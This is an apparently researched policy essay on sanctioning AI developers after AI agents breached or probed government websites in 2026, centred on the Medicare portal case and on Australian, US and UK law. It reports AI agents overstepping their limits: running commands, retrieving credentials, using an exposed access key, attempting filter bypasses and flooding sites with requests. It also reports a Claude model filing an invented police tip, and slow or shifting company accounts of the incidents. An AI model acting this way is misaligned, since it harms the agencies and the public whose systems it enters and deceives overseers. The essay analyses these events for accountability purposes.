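# Should government agencies and statistics offices be able to sanction AI companies?

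## The 2026 intrusions into government websites and the sanctions available

A regulatory sanction is a penalty or restriction that a public authority, or a court at its request, imposes for breaking a rule. For example, privacy regulators fine firms that lose customers' records, and aviation authorities ground airlines that neglect maintenance. In 2026, AI agents entered, or tried to enter, government computer systems, which made it a practical question whether public bodies should have similar powers over companies that develop AI. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking many steps on its own, such as browsing, running code and sending requests to websites.

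Most of these agents were looking for figures, so the systems they reached tended to belong to bodies that publish official data, a few of which are statistics offices. (A national statistics office, such as the Australian Bureau of Statistics or Statistics Canada, produces a country's official statistics.) The question is what the state should be able to do to a developer whose agent breaches a public system, and whether the agency whose system was breached should be the one to do it.

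### The Medicare portal

An Australian case drew the most attention. It was the first known instance of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026).

In June 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release. Using a model inside the company that built it, including for training and testing, without releasing it to the public is called internal deployment. The model ran without all the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduced much of the company's later account. OpenAI gives its models the kind of research questions users might ask, on many subjects, and expects them to answer from published statistics. This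 model had to find how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria, and it had difficulty getting the figure.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the chronology day by day, much of it from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. The agent first tried, and failed, to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics agency. It then went to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website for generating reports on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, runs the site. The agent got in between about four and five in the morning on 19 June, Canberra time. Some accounts give the date as 18 June because it was still that day in the United States.

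The order of events is not quite certain. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reported that the nonprofit research lab Transluce found traces of agents probing the Institute on 20 and 21 June, after the Medicare entry. There may have been more than one attempt.

OpenAI has given two differing descriptions of what the agent did inside the portal. In a September email to Services Australia, its security team wrote that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without a private account or password. The team said the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file, but that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI said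 publicly that the model had run commands, written files and retrieved internal files, aggregate statistics and credentials. In both accounts, OpenAI denied that the model had accessed patient records. That denial rests on OpenAI's own review and the government's stated belief, and nobody independent had confirmed it by early October, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a digest of the press coverage.

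Some security researchers doubted that the agent had needed to hack anything. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived copies of the site. For over a decade the portal had required no login. An upgrade in March 2025 added a login page but also a guest entrance that signed in any visitor automatically, and the site's code sent people looking for Medicare statistics to that entrance. The internal file names that the government complained about may have been in the same public code, and the files the agent "wrote" may have been chart images that the portal creates whenever someone requests a chart. This is a serious objection to the first official account, but a weaker one to OpenAI's later account, which appeared three days after Martin's article, because an open guest entrance explains how a visitor could reach the statistics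 but not how a visitor could obtain credentials. Unauthorised access means getting into data or functions of a computer that its operator has not opened to the person or program concerned, and by OpenAI's own description the agent did that. Outsiders could not check the description because neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs.

OpenAI did not notice the Medicare entry at the time. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and the company then began searching what it called billions of earlier training and evaluation runs for similar behaviour. Its security team had recorded the Medicare entry internally by 12 August. Four weeks later, at 2.42 am Canberra time on 10 September, the team emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public, offering a briefing and supporting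 evidence.

The agency was also slow to respond. Its staff checked the inbox once a day and found the message at 2.12 on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They began checking the reported weakness on Monday 14 September. On Tuesday they confirmed it with help from specialist testers and notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email arrived. Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September.

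Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September (24 September in Australia) in New York, where he was attending the United Nations. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that he also told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. Altman had met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier that month and, according to Marles, had not mentioned the breach.

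By Australian dates, 97 days passed between the entry and the announcement. OpenAI took at most 54 days to learn of the entry and at least 29 more to tell anyone, and another 14 passed between the email and the announcement. Each delay would need a different remedy. A legal deadline for reporting could have shortened the 29 days, but it would not have shortened the 54, which came from poor monitoring, or made staff check the public inbox more than once a day.

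OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and conceded that it "should have handled our response better". It said it had held back because it wanted to give the agencies a complete account. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. The company said it had cut off live internet access in the research environments concerned, so models there now receive stored copies of web pages. It also said its current monitoring would have caught the activity and alerted staff. It offered the affected agencies technical support and credits from a $1 billion fund. The government set up a taskforce and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. As of 24 September, OpenAI had faced no sanction.

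### The other government websites

OpenAI's September statement named three more Australian bodies, and the four cases differ. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, agents downloaded statistics that appear to have been public, and separate attempts to get around access controls failed. At the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, a model used a public crime-mapping tool that supplies its own credentials to any browser. The system returned configuration details, records of operational jobs, logs and website metadata. At the Victorian Department of Health, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey statistics and reporting settings. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of this material the department had meant to leave accessible.

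OpenAI told the Victorian department on 10 September, the New South Wales bureau on 18 September and the Institute only on 24 September, after the Prime Minister's announcement. Smalley and Greig (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the company had judged that the activity at the Institute did not meet its criterion for disclosure because it "seemed consistent with public access". OpenAI's statement did not otherwise explain its disclosure thresholds. A further disclosure, about the New South Wales national parks and wildlife service, followed within days.

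Outside Australia, the best evidence comes from Transluce, which searched the public records of two web services that agents had used as relays to reach other sites. One service scans web addresses for security threats. The other is a Portuguese web archive, which the lab added in a second report, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). The conduct in these records varies widely in seriousness, and any sanctions regime would have to account for those differences.

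Much of the agents' activity was ordinary collection of public data, which most official websites exist to allow. For example, agents copied publicly accessible material from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that they also reached Census Bureau data. Some headlines went further, such as *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites* (Moon, 2026). However, Transluce had found no instance in its American and Canadian records of agents obtaining information that was not already public.

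In aggressive probing, the next grade up, an agent uses a site in ways its operator did not intend, or sends it enormous numbers of requests, without trying to defeat a security control. Cable and colleagues found such activity on websites of the White House, the Departments of War, Justice and Commerce, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and state agencies in California, Maryland, Illinois, Texas and New York. Some of it broke the sites' explicit usage policies. Such probing can burden a public website without exposing confidential records, and a law that punishes only unauthorised access may not cover it.

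A smaller group of intrusions failed. On 17 June agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, including a crude attempt to make the database ignore its own filters. The data they sought matched a question in a public test of web-research skill, which asks which of four states had the most school counsellors per student reported as a victim of race-related harassment or bullying. On 28 May and 9 June, 899 requests reached the search page of Library and Archives Canada, apparently for divorce records from 1905 to 1911, and 13 of them contained attack code. Transluce does not confidently attribute the Canadian attempts to OpenAI. Officials in both countries reported no sign of compromise, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US and Canadian Government Sites* (2026). Agents also tried unsuccessfully to break into the University of New Mexico's digital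 library and Data USA, which republishes American government data.

None of these tasks had anything to do with hacking. In the earliest clear case, on 6 March, an agent was looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics. It first made a plain request for the data, then tried an online tool that renders web pages as text, and finally embedded a small program in a web address. Cable and colleagues think the whole series is consistent with agents having learned such habits over one or more training runs, though they do not regard this as proven. If they are right, the behaviour has a cause inside the company's own process that the company could change, which matters for sanctions. The lab saw similar activity as late as 16 September. OpenAI had announced stricter controls on 18 August, according to Nolan (2026), *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*.

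The only clearly successful intrusion on the public record is the one into the Medicare portal, though the New South Wales and Victorian cases arguably count too. Transluce's researchers saw only what the two relay services had kept, and they say they cannot rule out successful intrusions by other routes.

### Which of the victims were statistics bodies

| Body | Kind of body | Most serious conduct reported |
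|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Payments agency that also publishes Medicare figures | Successful intrusion |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Specialised national statistics agency | Failed intrusion |
| NSW Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | State crime statistics body | Technical data obtained through a public tool |
| Victorian Department of Health | State department with a health information agency | Data obtained with an exposed key |
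| US Census Bureau | National statistical agency | Access to data, no confirmed breach |
| US Department of Education | Government department that publishes survey data | Failed intrusion |
| Library and Archives Canada | National archive | Failed intrusion |

No national statistics office appears to have confirmed a successful breach. The Australian Bureau of Statistics was not among the four bodies in OpenAI's September statement, and the Canadian target was the archive, not Statistics Canada. The closest case is the US Census Bureau, the largest of several agencies that share the work of a national statistics office, but access to its data does not amount to a break-in.

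The case for giving statistics offices powers of their own therefore has to rest on their exposure to attack rather than on a record of successful attacks. These offices keep confidential returns from households and firms as well as the tables they publish, and they attract the sort of research question that set off the 2026 incidents. An agent that cannot find a number in the published tables has a reason to look for it in the confidential returns.

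### Whose agent it was

The Medicare agent was OpenAI's own. The company chose the model, the task and the safeguards, and it held the logs. Only OpenAI and the agency that ran the portal could have prevented the intrusion. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has disclosed similar incidents. In July it revealed that its agents had compromised the infrastructure of at least three organisations, which it did not name. In October it disclosed that a Claude model under test had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The model used the police's public tip form and did not break into any system, so a sanction limited to unauthorised access would not cover the case. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

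When a customer runs the agent, the developer may know very little about what it does. A business or government contractor may rent a model, write its instructions and connect it to the internet. At the committee hearing on 6 October, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised dealings with Australian government systems. Asked about customers, he could not say, and cited a policy under which the company retains no data, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The policy protects customers' privacy, but it also means the developer may have no evidence to give an injured agency. A rule that held only the developer responsible would let off the customer who gave the instructions.

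Criminals also use AI products, as in the attacks on Canadian government networks that came to light in late 2026. Those attacks are unrelated to the divorce-record searches at the Canadian archive. In a better-described case from the private sector, a Chinese-speaking attacker targeted South Korean banks using Claude agents and an AI tool for testing computer defences. In such cases a person intends the harm, and ordinary criminal law applies to that person. The developer is like a supplier whose goods a burglar has used. A regulator could fault it for weak safeguards or for ignoring signs of misuse, but not for the intrusion itself.

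Heavily fining a developer for the intrusion itself is easiest to defend if the developer ran the agent, and hardest if a criminal deceived the developer and evaded reasonable controls.

### What a sanction is, and the forms it can take

People use the word "sanction" loosely for any unpleasant consequence a company faces after an incident, including some that serve other purposes. Compensation aims to make good the victim's loss. If Services Australia recovered the cost of rebuilding its portal, that would be compensation, and the sum might be small for an intrusion that exposed no patient records. Criminal punishment follows a conviction, which normally requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Computer offences also usually require that somebody knew the access was unauthorised, which is a difficult test to apply when a program gained the access without a person operating it. An agency can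 use contract remedies, such as ending an agreement or withholding payment, only if it has a contract with the company that covers the conduct.

A regulator can impose a sanction without a loss to the agency, a conviction or a contract, but the company must have broken a rule. In the Medicare case, that rule was missing or uncertain. By early October no authority had found the access unlawful, and the government was still investigating whether it was. OpenAI's apology and its credits for the agencies were not sanctions of any of these kinds, because the company chose what to offer.

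Legislators and regulators have five main tools to choose from:

- An incident reporting duty obliges a company to tell an authority about a defined kind of event within a set time.
- A civil penalty is a sum of money payable to the state for breaking a rule, without a criminal conviction.
- A failure-to-prevent offence applies when a company did not take reasonable steps to stop a defined harm, so that prosecutors need not show that anyone in the company wanted it to happen.
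- A licence is permission that a company must hold before an activity begins, and the authority that grants it can attach conditions, suspend it or withdraw it.
- A withdrawal order requires a company to take a model out of use, and it would have touched the Medicare agent only if it extended to internal deployment, because the public never had access to that model.

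## Proving that a company is responsible for what its AI agent did

Before a public authority can punish a company for an AI agent's intrusion, it has to establish that the agent was the company's, that the agent's access was unauthorised, that the company was at fault in the way the law requires, and that the law applies to a company based abroad. The standard of proof depends on the sanction. A civil penalty, unlike a conviction, normally requires only that the allegation is more likely true than not, although Australian courts look for stronger evidence when the allegation is serious.

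In the Medicare case, OpenAI admitted that the agent was its own, so nobody had to prove it. Fault is much harder to prove, and a prosecution would probably have failed on that point.

### Tracing an agent to a company

A public agency whose system was breached usually starts with its own server logs, which record the internet address each request came from. In many of the 2026 incidents, the agents had sent their requests through relay services, so the logs would have shown the address of a Portuguese web archive or a security scanner rather than the agent's. An investigator would then need the relay's records, and would have to find evidence in them linking the requests to a developer.

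The clues were unusually good in the case of the US Department of Education. Cable and colleagues found that more than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai". Of these, 99.6% used the search settings needed for the question about school counsellors in Google's public web-research test. This suggests that an OpenAI agent was practising or taking the test, but anyone can download the test, and the sender of a request can choose the tag's text. Transluce had doubts about attribution in the case of the Canadian archive because its only evidence was that the tactics and timing resembled those of activity it had already linked to OpenAI. A regulator could reasonably open an investigation in either case, but it would struggle to justify a fine on the Canadian evidence.

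Public records are even weaker evidence of what an agent was trying to do and what it obtained. In the 40 seconds before the attempted break-in at the Education site, the agents entered odd values where the number of a US state belonged, including zero, minus one, 999 and a blank. They may have been looking for a weakness, or clumsily working out how the site numbers the states. Transluce could not tell which without the agents' reasoning traces, the text a model produces as it works through a task. Asymmetric Security, a cybersecurity company that also looked into the agents' activity, found that public records were not enough to determine what the agents had taken.

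The developer holds most of the missing evidence. Its logs can show which run or which customer sent a request, what instructions the model had, what commands it issued and what came back. Its internal messages can show when staff first noticed. The power to compel these records would help a regulator establish who caused a breach, how serious it was and whether the company was at fault. Without that power, a regulator has to rely on the company's description, and OpenAI gave two different descriptions of the Medicare intrusion in under three weeks.

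Companies in Australia and the United States cannot refuse to hand over documents on the ground that the documents might incriminate them. The High Court of Australia settled this for Australian companies in 1993, in a pollution regulator's case against the oil company Caltex. The bigger obstacle is that an Australian search warrant has no force in California, so police would have to ask the American government for help. A regulator could avoid some of the delay if its statute required the companies it supervises to keep logs and produce them on request, with a penalty for refusing.

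Developers have fair objections to such a power. Logs contain customers' confidential work and details of unreleased models, and storing billions of runs costs money. Some customers also pay for the developer to keep none of their data. A narrower rule that covered only runs in which an agent had live internet access, required the company to keep those logs for a fixed period, and required the regulator to keep them confidential would meet many of these objections.

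### Where public data ends

US courts have done the most to define the boundary between reading a website and breaking into it. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, prohibits accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding the access a person has.

*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a police sergeant in Georgia who took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He was entitled to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because a person exceeds authorised access only by entering areas of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases. Entering a permitted area for an improper purpose does not count. The Court did not decide whether a written policy can put an area off limits or whether only a technical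 barrier can.

In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), hiQ, a data analytics company, had copied public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn told it to stop. The federal appeals court for the western states concluded that the ban on access without authorisation probably does not apply to pages open to everyone. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, reads the decision as permitting any scraping that does not bypass a login or other barrier. That goes a little too far, because the ruling concerned a temporary injunction and a lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. A website's terms of use can therefore still matter in a contract claim even when they do not support a hacking charge.

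On this approach, copying public filings from the Securities and Exchange Commission was lawful. Aggressively probing other American sites was probably lawful under the hacking statute too, even where it broke their usage policies. The attack on the Education site's filters is closer to an attempted offence, though the defence would point out that the data behind the filters was public. The exposed access key at the Victorian Department of Health is a clearer case, because carelessly leaving a key in view does not entitle a stranger to use it.

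Australian law draws a similar line. The basic offence in the Criminal Code protects only "restricted data", meaning data behind an access control system, so the Medicare portal's open guest entrance is a serious difficulty for a prosecutor. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told The Record that it was unclear whether the incident was a hack in the normal sense. He spoke before OpenAI said that its model had run commands and retrieved credentials. A prosecutor would build the case on those acts rather than on the statistics.

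Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 does not require the data to have been behind an access control. Access is unauthorised if the person is not entitled to control that kind of access and has no consent from someone who is. In principle, that could cover a page with no access control, but the prosecution must also prove that the person knew they lacked consent, which is hard when the page looks open. In all three countries, a case is much easier to prove if the agency had a working access control on its non-public data.

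### What the company intended or knew

The main computer offences all depend on a state of mind.

| Offence | Conduct | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Criminal Code, section 478.1 | Causing unauthorised access to restricted data, or changing it | Intending the access or change, and knowing it is unauthorised |
| Australian Criminal Code, section 477.1 | Causing unauthorised access, changes to data or disruption of communications | Knowing it is unauthorised, and intending to commit or assist a serious offence |
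| Australian Criminal Code, section 477.2 | Causing unauthorised changes to data | Knowing they are unauthorised, and being reckless about whether they impair the data or the computer |
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, section 1030(a)(2) | Obtaining information by unauthorised access, or by exceeding authorised access | Intending that access |
| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 1 | Making a computer perform a function in order to get unauthorised access | Intending to get access, and knowing it is unauthorised |
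| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3 | Doing an unauthorised act in relation to a computer | Knowing it is unauthorised, and intending to impair a computer or being reckless about it |

The US Justice Department holds prosecutors to a stricter test than the wording of the statute does. They must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised at the time (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

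These rules work well enough when an employee does the hacking. American courts treat an employee's acts and intentions as the company's if the employee was doing their job and meant, at least in part, to benefit the company. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the July break-in at Hugging Face would make them read like a criminal indictment with a confession in it. The comparison shows how serious the conduct was, but it also shows a gap in the law, because the rules depend on a human employee's intentions and an AI agent did the hacking.

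In law, an "agent" is a person who agrees to act for someone else, such as a broker, whereas an AI agent is not a person and has not agreed to anything. "An AI agent has no legal personality, so it cannot hold intent", the lawyer Blaine Hattie said in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). Hattie added that a prosecutor would have to prove what the person or company that deployed the agent intended or knew, which is very difficult when the agent did something nobody directed or foresaw. Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor at the University of New South Wales, also said the central issue is attributing intention and awareness to the company, according to 정 (2026), in *AI가 접근제한 우회해 호주 정부 비공개 자료 열람⋯책임은 누구에게*.

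A person who sets a program to break into a computer commits the offence personally. Under Australia's Criminal Code, a person also "causes" unauthorised access if their conduct substantially contributes to it. OpenAI's staff started the run, gave the model its task and connected it to the internet, and a court could well find that this was a substantial contribution. The conduct can therefore be the company's own. The remaining difficulty in proving the offence is that nobody at the company both intended the access and knew it was unauthorised.

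The company's general experience might fill that gap. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that only the first company to suffer such an incident can plausibly plead ignorance, because after the second, third or fourth, developers know what their agents can do. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, would not rely on the Act in its current form to deal with these hacks.

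Bailey has the stronger argument on the present wording, at least for the early incidents. Knowing that agents sometimes break into websites is different from knowing that a particular run will do so. Under the Australian Code, a person knows something if they are aware that it exists or will exist in the ordinary course of events. A developer that kept running a model which routinely forced its way past access controls might meet that test. A developer aware only of a substantial risk would at most be reckless, and recklessness about whether access is authorised is not enough for any of the Australian offences in the table. Kajunju's argument becomes stronger with each incident, and it will be considerably stronger for anything that happens after September 2026.

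### The corporate culture rule

Australia has an unusual provision that might seem well suited to this problem. Part 2.5 of the Criminal Code treats a company as having intended or known something if the company "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted" the offence. Prosecutors can prove this through the conduct of the board or a senior manager. They can also prove it by showing that the company's culture encouraged, tolerated or led to breaches of the relevant provision, or that the company failed to maintain a culture requiring compliance. The Code defines culture to include any attitude, policy, rule or practice in the company as a whole or in the part of it where the activity took place.

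Prosecutors would have some evidence to use in the Medicare case. OpenAI had run the model with reduced safeguards and taken weeks to notice the entry, and agents had been trying similar techniques on other sites since March. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the company's cybersecurity was "woeful" and that it could easily have stopped the intrusions. Dana McKay of RMIT University objected to calling the behaviour misaligned, because developers build these models to overcome obstacles. If OpenAI rewarded its models for finding answers regardless of how they got them, that could count as a practice that led to the offence.

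The defence would have more arguments. There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew about the Medicare entry in June. The company culture at issue has to concern compliance with the hacking provision itself, and failing to monitor a research system closely is quite different from tolerating hacking. OpenAI looked for similar cases after the Hugging Face break-in, although it was slow to report what it found. The drafters also had human offenders in mind. One factor for a court is whether the employee, agent or officer who committed the offence reasonably expected that a senior manager would have allowed it. Software has no such expectation, so this factor would be of little use to the court.

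There is little case law to help either side. The Australian Law Reform Commission's 2020 review of corporate crime found that courts had rarely considered the culture provisions. A prosecution of OpenAI would have been a test case with an uncertain outcome, and the best evidence, such as training records and any staff warnings, would have been in the United States.

### Whether the law reaches a foreign company

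Australian criminal law applies even though OpenAI ran the Medicare agent from outside Australia. The Code's computer offences cover conduct that takes place wholly abroad if it has a result in Australia, such as entry into an Australian server. A foreign defendant can escape liability if its own country has no corresponding offence, but the United States has one, so an American company could not use this exception. The Attorney-General must consent to prosecuting a foreign defendant whose conduct took place wholly abroad, so the decision to prosecute is partly political.

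British law applies to a foreign hacker who targets a computer in the United Kingdom. American law protects computers outside the United States if their use affects American commerce or communications, so American prosecutors could in principle charge an American developer over an intrusion in Canberra.

Regulatory laws need more care, because they often apply only to companies that sell a product or carry on business in the country. The model that entered the Medicare portal was not on sale anywhere. Australia could still regulate OpenAI because it sells ChatGPT to Australians, but a law that covers only suppliers could miss a developer with no Australian customers. In a 2023 privacy case, an Australian tribunal held that Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, carried on business in Australia by repeatedly collecting images from servers there. A legislature that wanted certainty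 would apply the duty to any developer whose agent interacts with a computer in the country. The government might still be unable to collect a penalty from a company with few assets there.

### Why OpenAI faces no criminal penalty in Australia

Anthony Albanese said in September that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could be criminally charged, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). By 10 November, the Guardian had reported that the company would not face criminal penalties over the Medicare incident, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

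The government has given no official reason. Journalists asked Albanese that day whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government published the recommendations of its rapid review of the incident but withheld the findings, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

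The most likely explanation is that prosecutors could not have proved knowledge. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, came close to confirming this at the same press conference when he said that nobody should be able to argue they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The open guest entrance and the minor harm would also have counted against a prosecution. Albanese called the direct implications minor. The reforms he announced will not change the outcome, because new criminal offences do not normally apply to earlier conduct.

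### Negligence

Legislators have four main ways to deal with the missing state of mind. The most familiar is to make carelessness enough.

Under the Australian Code, a defendant is criminally negligent only if they fell so far short of reasonable care, and ran so high a risk, that the conduct deserves criminal punishment. The Code already allows a court to judge a company's conduct as a whole, even if no single employee was negligent, and to consider poor supervision or systems that failed to pass information to the right people. However, the existing hacking offences do not cover negligence, so Parliament would have to create a new offence that does.

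US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that takes this approach for developers (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would face criminal and civil liability if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking. Both the federal government and state attorneys general could bring cases. Splitting the duties is sensible when the operator rents the model from the developer.

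The main argument against a negligence standard is that nobody has settled what reasonable care in running an AI agent involves. A court would decide this knowing that the intrusion had happened, and might treat as obvious a precaution that few people had thought of at the time. Researchers might then avoid useful experiments for fear of prosecution.

This argument has some merit, but less than it had a year ago. Walsh's suggested precaution, disconnecting the machine from the internet, is a familiar one. OpenAI later switched to stored web pages, which suggests that it could have done so earlier, with some loss of realism. As developers publish their safety practices, courts will also be able to judge developers' conduct against those practices instead of relying on hindsight.

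### Strict liability

A stricter rule would hold the developer liable for what its agent did, however careful the developer had been. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that Ohm urged Congress to adopt this rule, known as strict liability, but also thought that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could already support civil cases.

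An agency harmed by an AI agent would struggle to prove that a foreign developer was careless. The developer chose to run the agent, profits from it and can do the most to make it safer, so there is a good argument that it should bear the cost of accidents. Legislators in the United States have started to move in this direction on compensation. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office, describes a bill that would classify AI systems as products, so that people could bring product liability claims for harm the systems cause. California's AB 316 is narrower. It stops defendants in civil cases from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but the claimant must still prove everything else.

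Punishing a company without proof of fault is harder to justify than making it pay compensation. A company that took every known precaution would receive the same conviction as one that took none, even though it could not have foreseen what its AI agent did. It might also be punished because a criminal misused its model despite reasonable controls.

Supporters can reply that the law should not require developers to foresee the exact event. Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted that a question about skin medicines would lead to the Medicare portal, but a developer that connects a persistent agent to the live internet can predict that it will sometimes go where it should not. Many countries also accept strict liability for pollution. These arguments justify making developers pay for investigations and repairs, and perhaps imposing a modest civil penalty when the developer ran the agent itself,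 but they don't justify the stigma of a serious criminal conviction. Even for strict liability offences, the Australian Code excuses a defendant who made an honest and reasonable mistake about the facts.

### A regulatory duty of care

A regulator could avoid the question of intent by enforcing a continuing duty to run AI systems safely. Australia is planning such a regime. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) lists six proposed obligations, including keeping security controls in place at every stage of development and deployment, identifying and reducing major risks, and allowing independent assessment of models. A new AI safety regulator could impose heavy penalties for breaches.

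In a case like the Medicare one, the regulator would ask whether OpenAI had adequate controls on a research model with internet access. It would not have to prove that anyone knew about the portal, and it could act before an intrusion. Because the obligations cover development as well as deployment, they should extend to models that a company never releases, though this will depend on the final wording.

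Under a broad duty, a company may not know what "major risks" includes until the regulator accuses it of missing one. Detailed rules would be clearer, but they go out of date quickly and can reward paperwork over safety. The regulator also needs staff who can judge whether a company's controls are sound, and Prins Ralson, who heads the Australian Computer Society, asked where those people were in the government's plan. The proposals include a duty to respond to updated standards, which should help keep requirements current but doesn't address staffing.

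A duty of care also separates failing to control an agent from failing to report what it did, two faults that public debate has tended to mix. In *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, Daniel Stone (2026) points out that the software took actions its creators did not intend, but that OpenAI was responsible for telling the government once it found out. A regulator could find the company's controls in June defensible and base the penalty on its silence in August.

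### Failure to prevent

The Australian review recommends that the Attorney-General's Department consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches of the new regulatory duties (Recommendation 8). It also recommends considering a separate "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply if a model engaged in "harmful conduct" and its developer had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. The government has accepted the recommendation, but this commits it only to exploring the options, and it has not published a draft.

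The idea comes from the law on corporate bribery and fraud. Under the UK Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Australia adopted a similar offence for the bribery of foreign officials in 2024. Since September 2025, large organisations in the UK have also been liable for failing to prevent fraud by employees and others acting for them, though they have a defence if they had reasonable procedures to prevent it. None of these offences requires the prosecution to show that a director knew about the bribery or fraud.

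The analogy is imperfect because the bribery and fraud offences require a crime by a human being, such as the salesperson who paid the bribe. An AI agent cannot commit a crime, so an offence copied directly from these would have no underlying crime. Recommendation 8 refers to "harmful conduct" instead, which is far too vague for a criminal statute because it might include a chatbot's bad medical advice as easily as an intrusion. Parliament could fix this with Ohm's substitution, under which the agent's conduct would count if it would have been a computer offence had a person done it knowingly.

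In the bribery and fraud offences, the company has to prove that its procedures were good enough. Recommendation 8, as worded, seems to require the prosecution to prove that the company did not take reasonable steps, and a foreign developer would hold almost all of the evidence. Placing the burden of proof on the company would be more practical, because it knows what precautions it took. Critics can fairly object that a defendant would then have to prove its innocence on the main issue in the case. A compromise would leave the burden with the prosecution and give investigators the power to make the company hand over logs and safety records.

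The objection about unforeseeable behaviour is weaker against this offence than against strict liability, because a company that took reasonable steps is not guilty. But if "reasonable" comes to mean whatever would have stopped the last incident, the offence will in effect become strict liability. To prevent that, the statute or official guidance would need to base the test on what developers knew and could practicably do at the time of the run. Under that test, OpenAI would have had an arguable defence in June 2026, when the behaviour was still little understood, although its failure to notice the entry for weeks would have weakened its case. Its defence would be much weaker if the same thing happened now.

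## Mandatory incident reporting

A regulator cannot penalise a company for an intrusion the regulator does not know about. The Australian government learned of the Medicare intrusion because OpenAI chose to email Services Australia. The email came 83 days after OpenAI's agent got in and at least 29 days after the company's security team had recorded the entry. No Australian law clearly required OpenAI to send it. An incident reporting duty would have required the company to notify the government.

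Europe, the United States and Australia already have several incident reporting duties, but almost none would have covered the Medicare case. Their drafters had in mind a developer reporting a catastrophe or a victim reporting an attack on its own systems, and that case was neither.

### How a reporting duty works

Legislators first have to define which events companies must report. They can define them by harm, such as a death, or by conduct, such as an AI agent getting past an access control. A harm test produces fewer reports, but it misses serious failures of control that happen to do little damage.

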